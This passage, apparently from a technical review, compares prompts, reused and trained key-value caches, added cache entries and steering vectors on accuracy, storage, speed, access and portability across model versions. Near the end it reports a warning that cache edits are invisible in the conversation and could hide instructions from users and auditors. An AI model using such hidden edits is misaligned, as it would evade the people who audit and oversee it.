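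They explain the pattern by where each kind of state enters the calculation. Keys compete with one another in the softmax, while hidden states pass to the next layer by addition. Keys are sensitive, but the tests also differ in how complete the replacement was. Overwriting the hidden states of the answer tokens at layer 12 gives those tokens the sender's keys and values at every layer above, which for later tokens is the same as replacing both with exact copies at all those layers. Accuracy hardly rose when Deng and colleagues replaced keys, values or both at only one layer, but exact replacement at every layer reproduced the whole effect in Gao and Gao's exchange of labels. It therefore seems safer to conclude that transferring a fact requires exact entries at many layers than that a cache cannot be replaced.

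#### Content and style

A general behavior can survive averaging because the same shift is useful in many places, but averaging many facts together loses the individual facts. Adding entries to the stored keys and values keeps the facts separate, as the list of telephone extensions required. Overwriting a hidden state also works, but someone has to know in advance which fact the question needs and which token should hold it.

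One of Pustovit's tests combined cached entries with a shift to the stored values. On 200 questions, Qwen3-8B scored 20.5 per cent without the relevant paragraphs and 72.5 per cent with their cached entries. A value shift towards formal language made the answers longer and more formal, but on its own it lowered accuracy to 15.0 per cent. Combining the entries with a weak shift kept accuracy at 72 to 73 per cent and raised the formality score from 0.20 to 0.24. When the shift was set to the strength that had worked best for programming style, accuracy fell to 40.5 per cent. If a prompt contains both facts and a manner of speaking, it may therefore make sense to keep the facts as entries and turn only the manner into a shift.

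### Storage, speed and access

The table compares the options for a prompt of 1,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, at two bytes per number. The sizes are calculated from the model's dimensions. The row for a trained cache is based on 128 entries, the smallest size that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained. The row for added text is based on one entry per prompt token at five layers.

| Method | Storage | Preparation | Access needed |
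|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 131 MB while running | none | text input |
| Reused cache | 131 MB | one prefill | saving and loading the cache |
| Trained cache | 17 MB | training for each document | writing to the cache; gradients during training |
| Added text at five layers | 20 MB | a few passes, choosing heads | changing the attention calculation |
| Cache steering | 131 kB, or 66 kB for values only | hundreds of passes, searching for strengths | writing to the cache once |
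| One-layer steering vector | 8 kB | similar to cache steering | changing hidden states during generation |

Storage matters most for very long prompts. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the model's weights and only four caches of 120,000 tokens, so it can serve only a few users with different documents at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured a 77-fold drop in the tokens per second one processor could produce when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Their trained caches raised the rate about 26-fold compared with full documents. Training takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors for each document, so it is worthwhile only if many people ask about that document. Users who share one prompt can also share its cache, in which case a trained cache saves much less.

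Some reported storage savings depend on how papers count entries. Liu and colleagues estimate that their added entries need up to 118 times less storage than a prompt. Using only five of 48 layers accounts for a factor of 9.6. The rest has to come from counting fewer entries than the prompt has tokens, and they count an entry only once when several requests share it.

Speed is a less clear reason to prefer one method. Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token for both cache steering and the unsteered model, and 15 for activation steering. But adding one vector takes a few thousand additions, while the rest of the model requires billions of multiplications, so most of the difference probably comes from the software that interrupts the model at each step. In Liu and colleagues' timing test, the model produced 51.4 tokens per second with the added entries and 46.4 with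 the prompt, but the prompted run finished three hours earlier because its answers were shorter.

Every method except prompting requires more access than most commercial services give their users, although some services reuse a prompt's cache automatically. The edits don't appear in the visible conversation, and Liu and colleagues warn that someone could use them to hide instructions from users and auditors.

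The stored numbers are also tied to one model. Deng and colleagues trained a receiver to read caches from copies of itself, then gave it caches from closely related models. Caches from a version trained to follow instructions worked as well as those from the original, with 55 per cent of answers correct. Caches from a version trained for programming gave 13 per cent accuracy, below the score without any help, even though they had a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the receiver's own. When a provider updates the model, a user may have to rebuild every saved cache and vector, but can reuse the prompt text unchanged.
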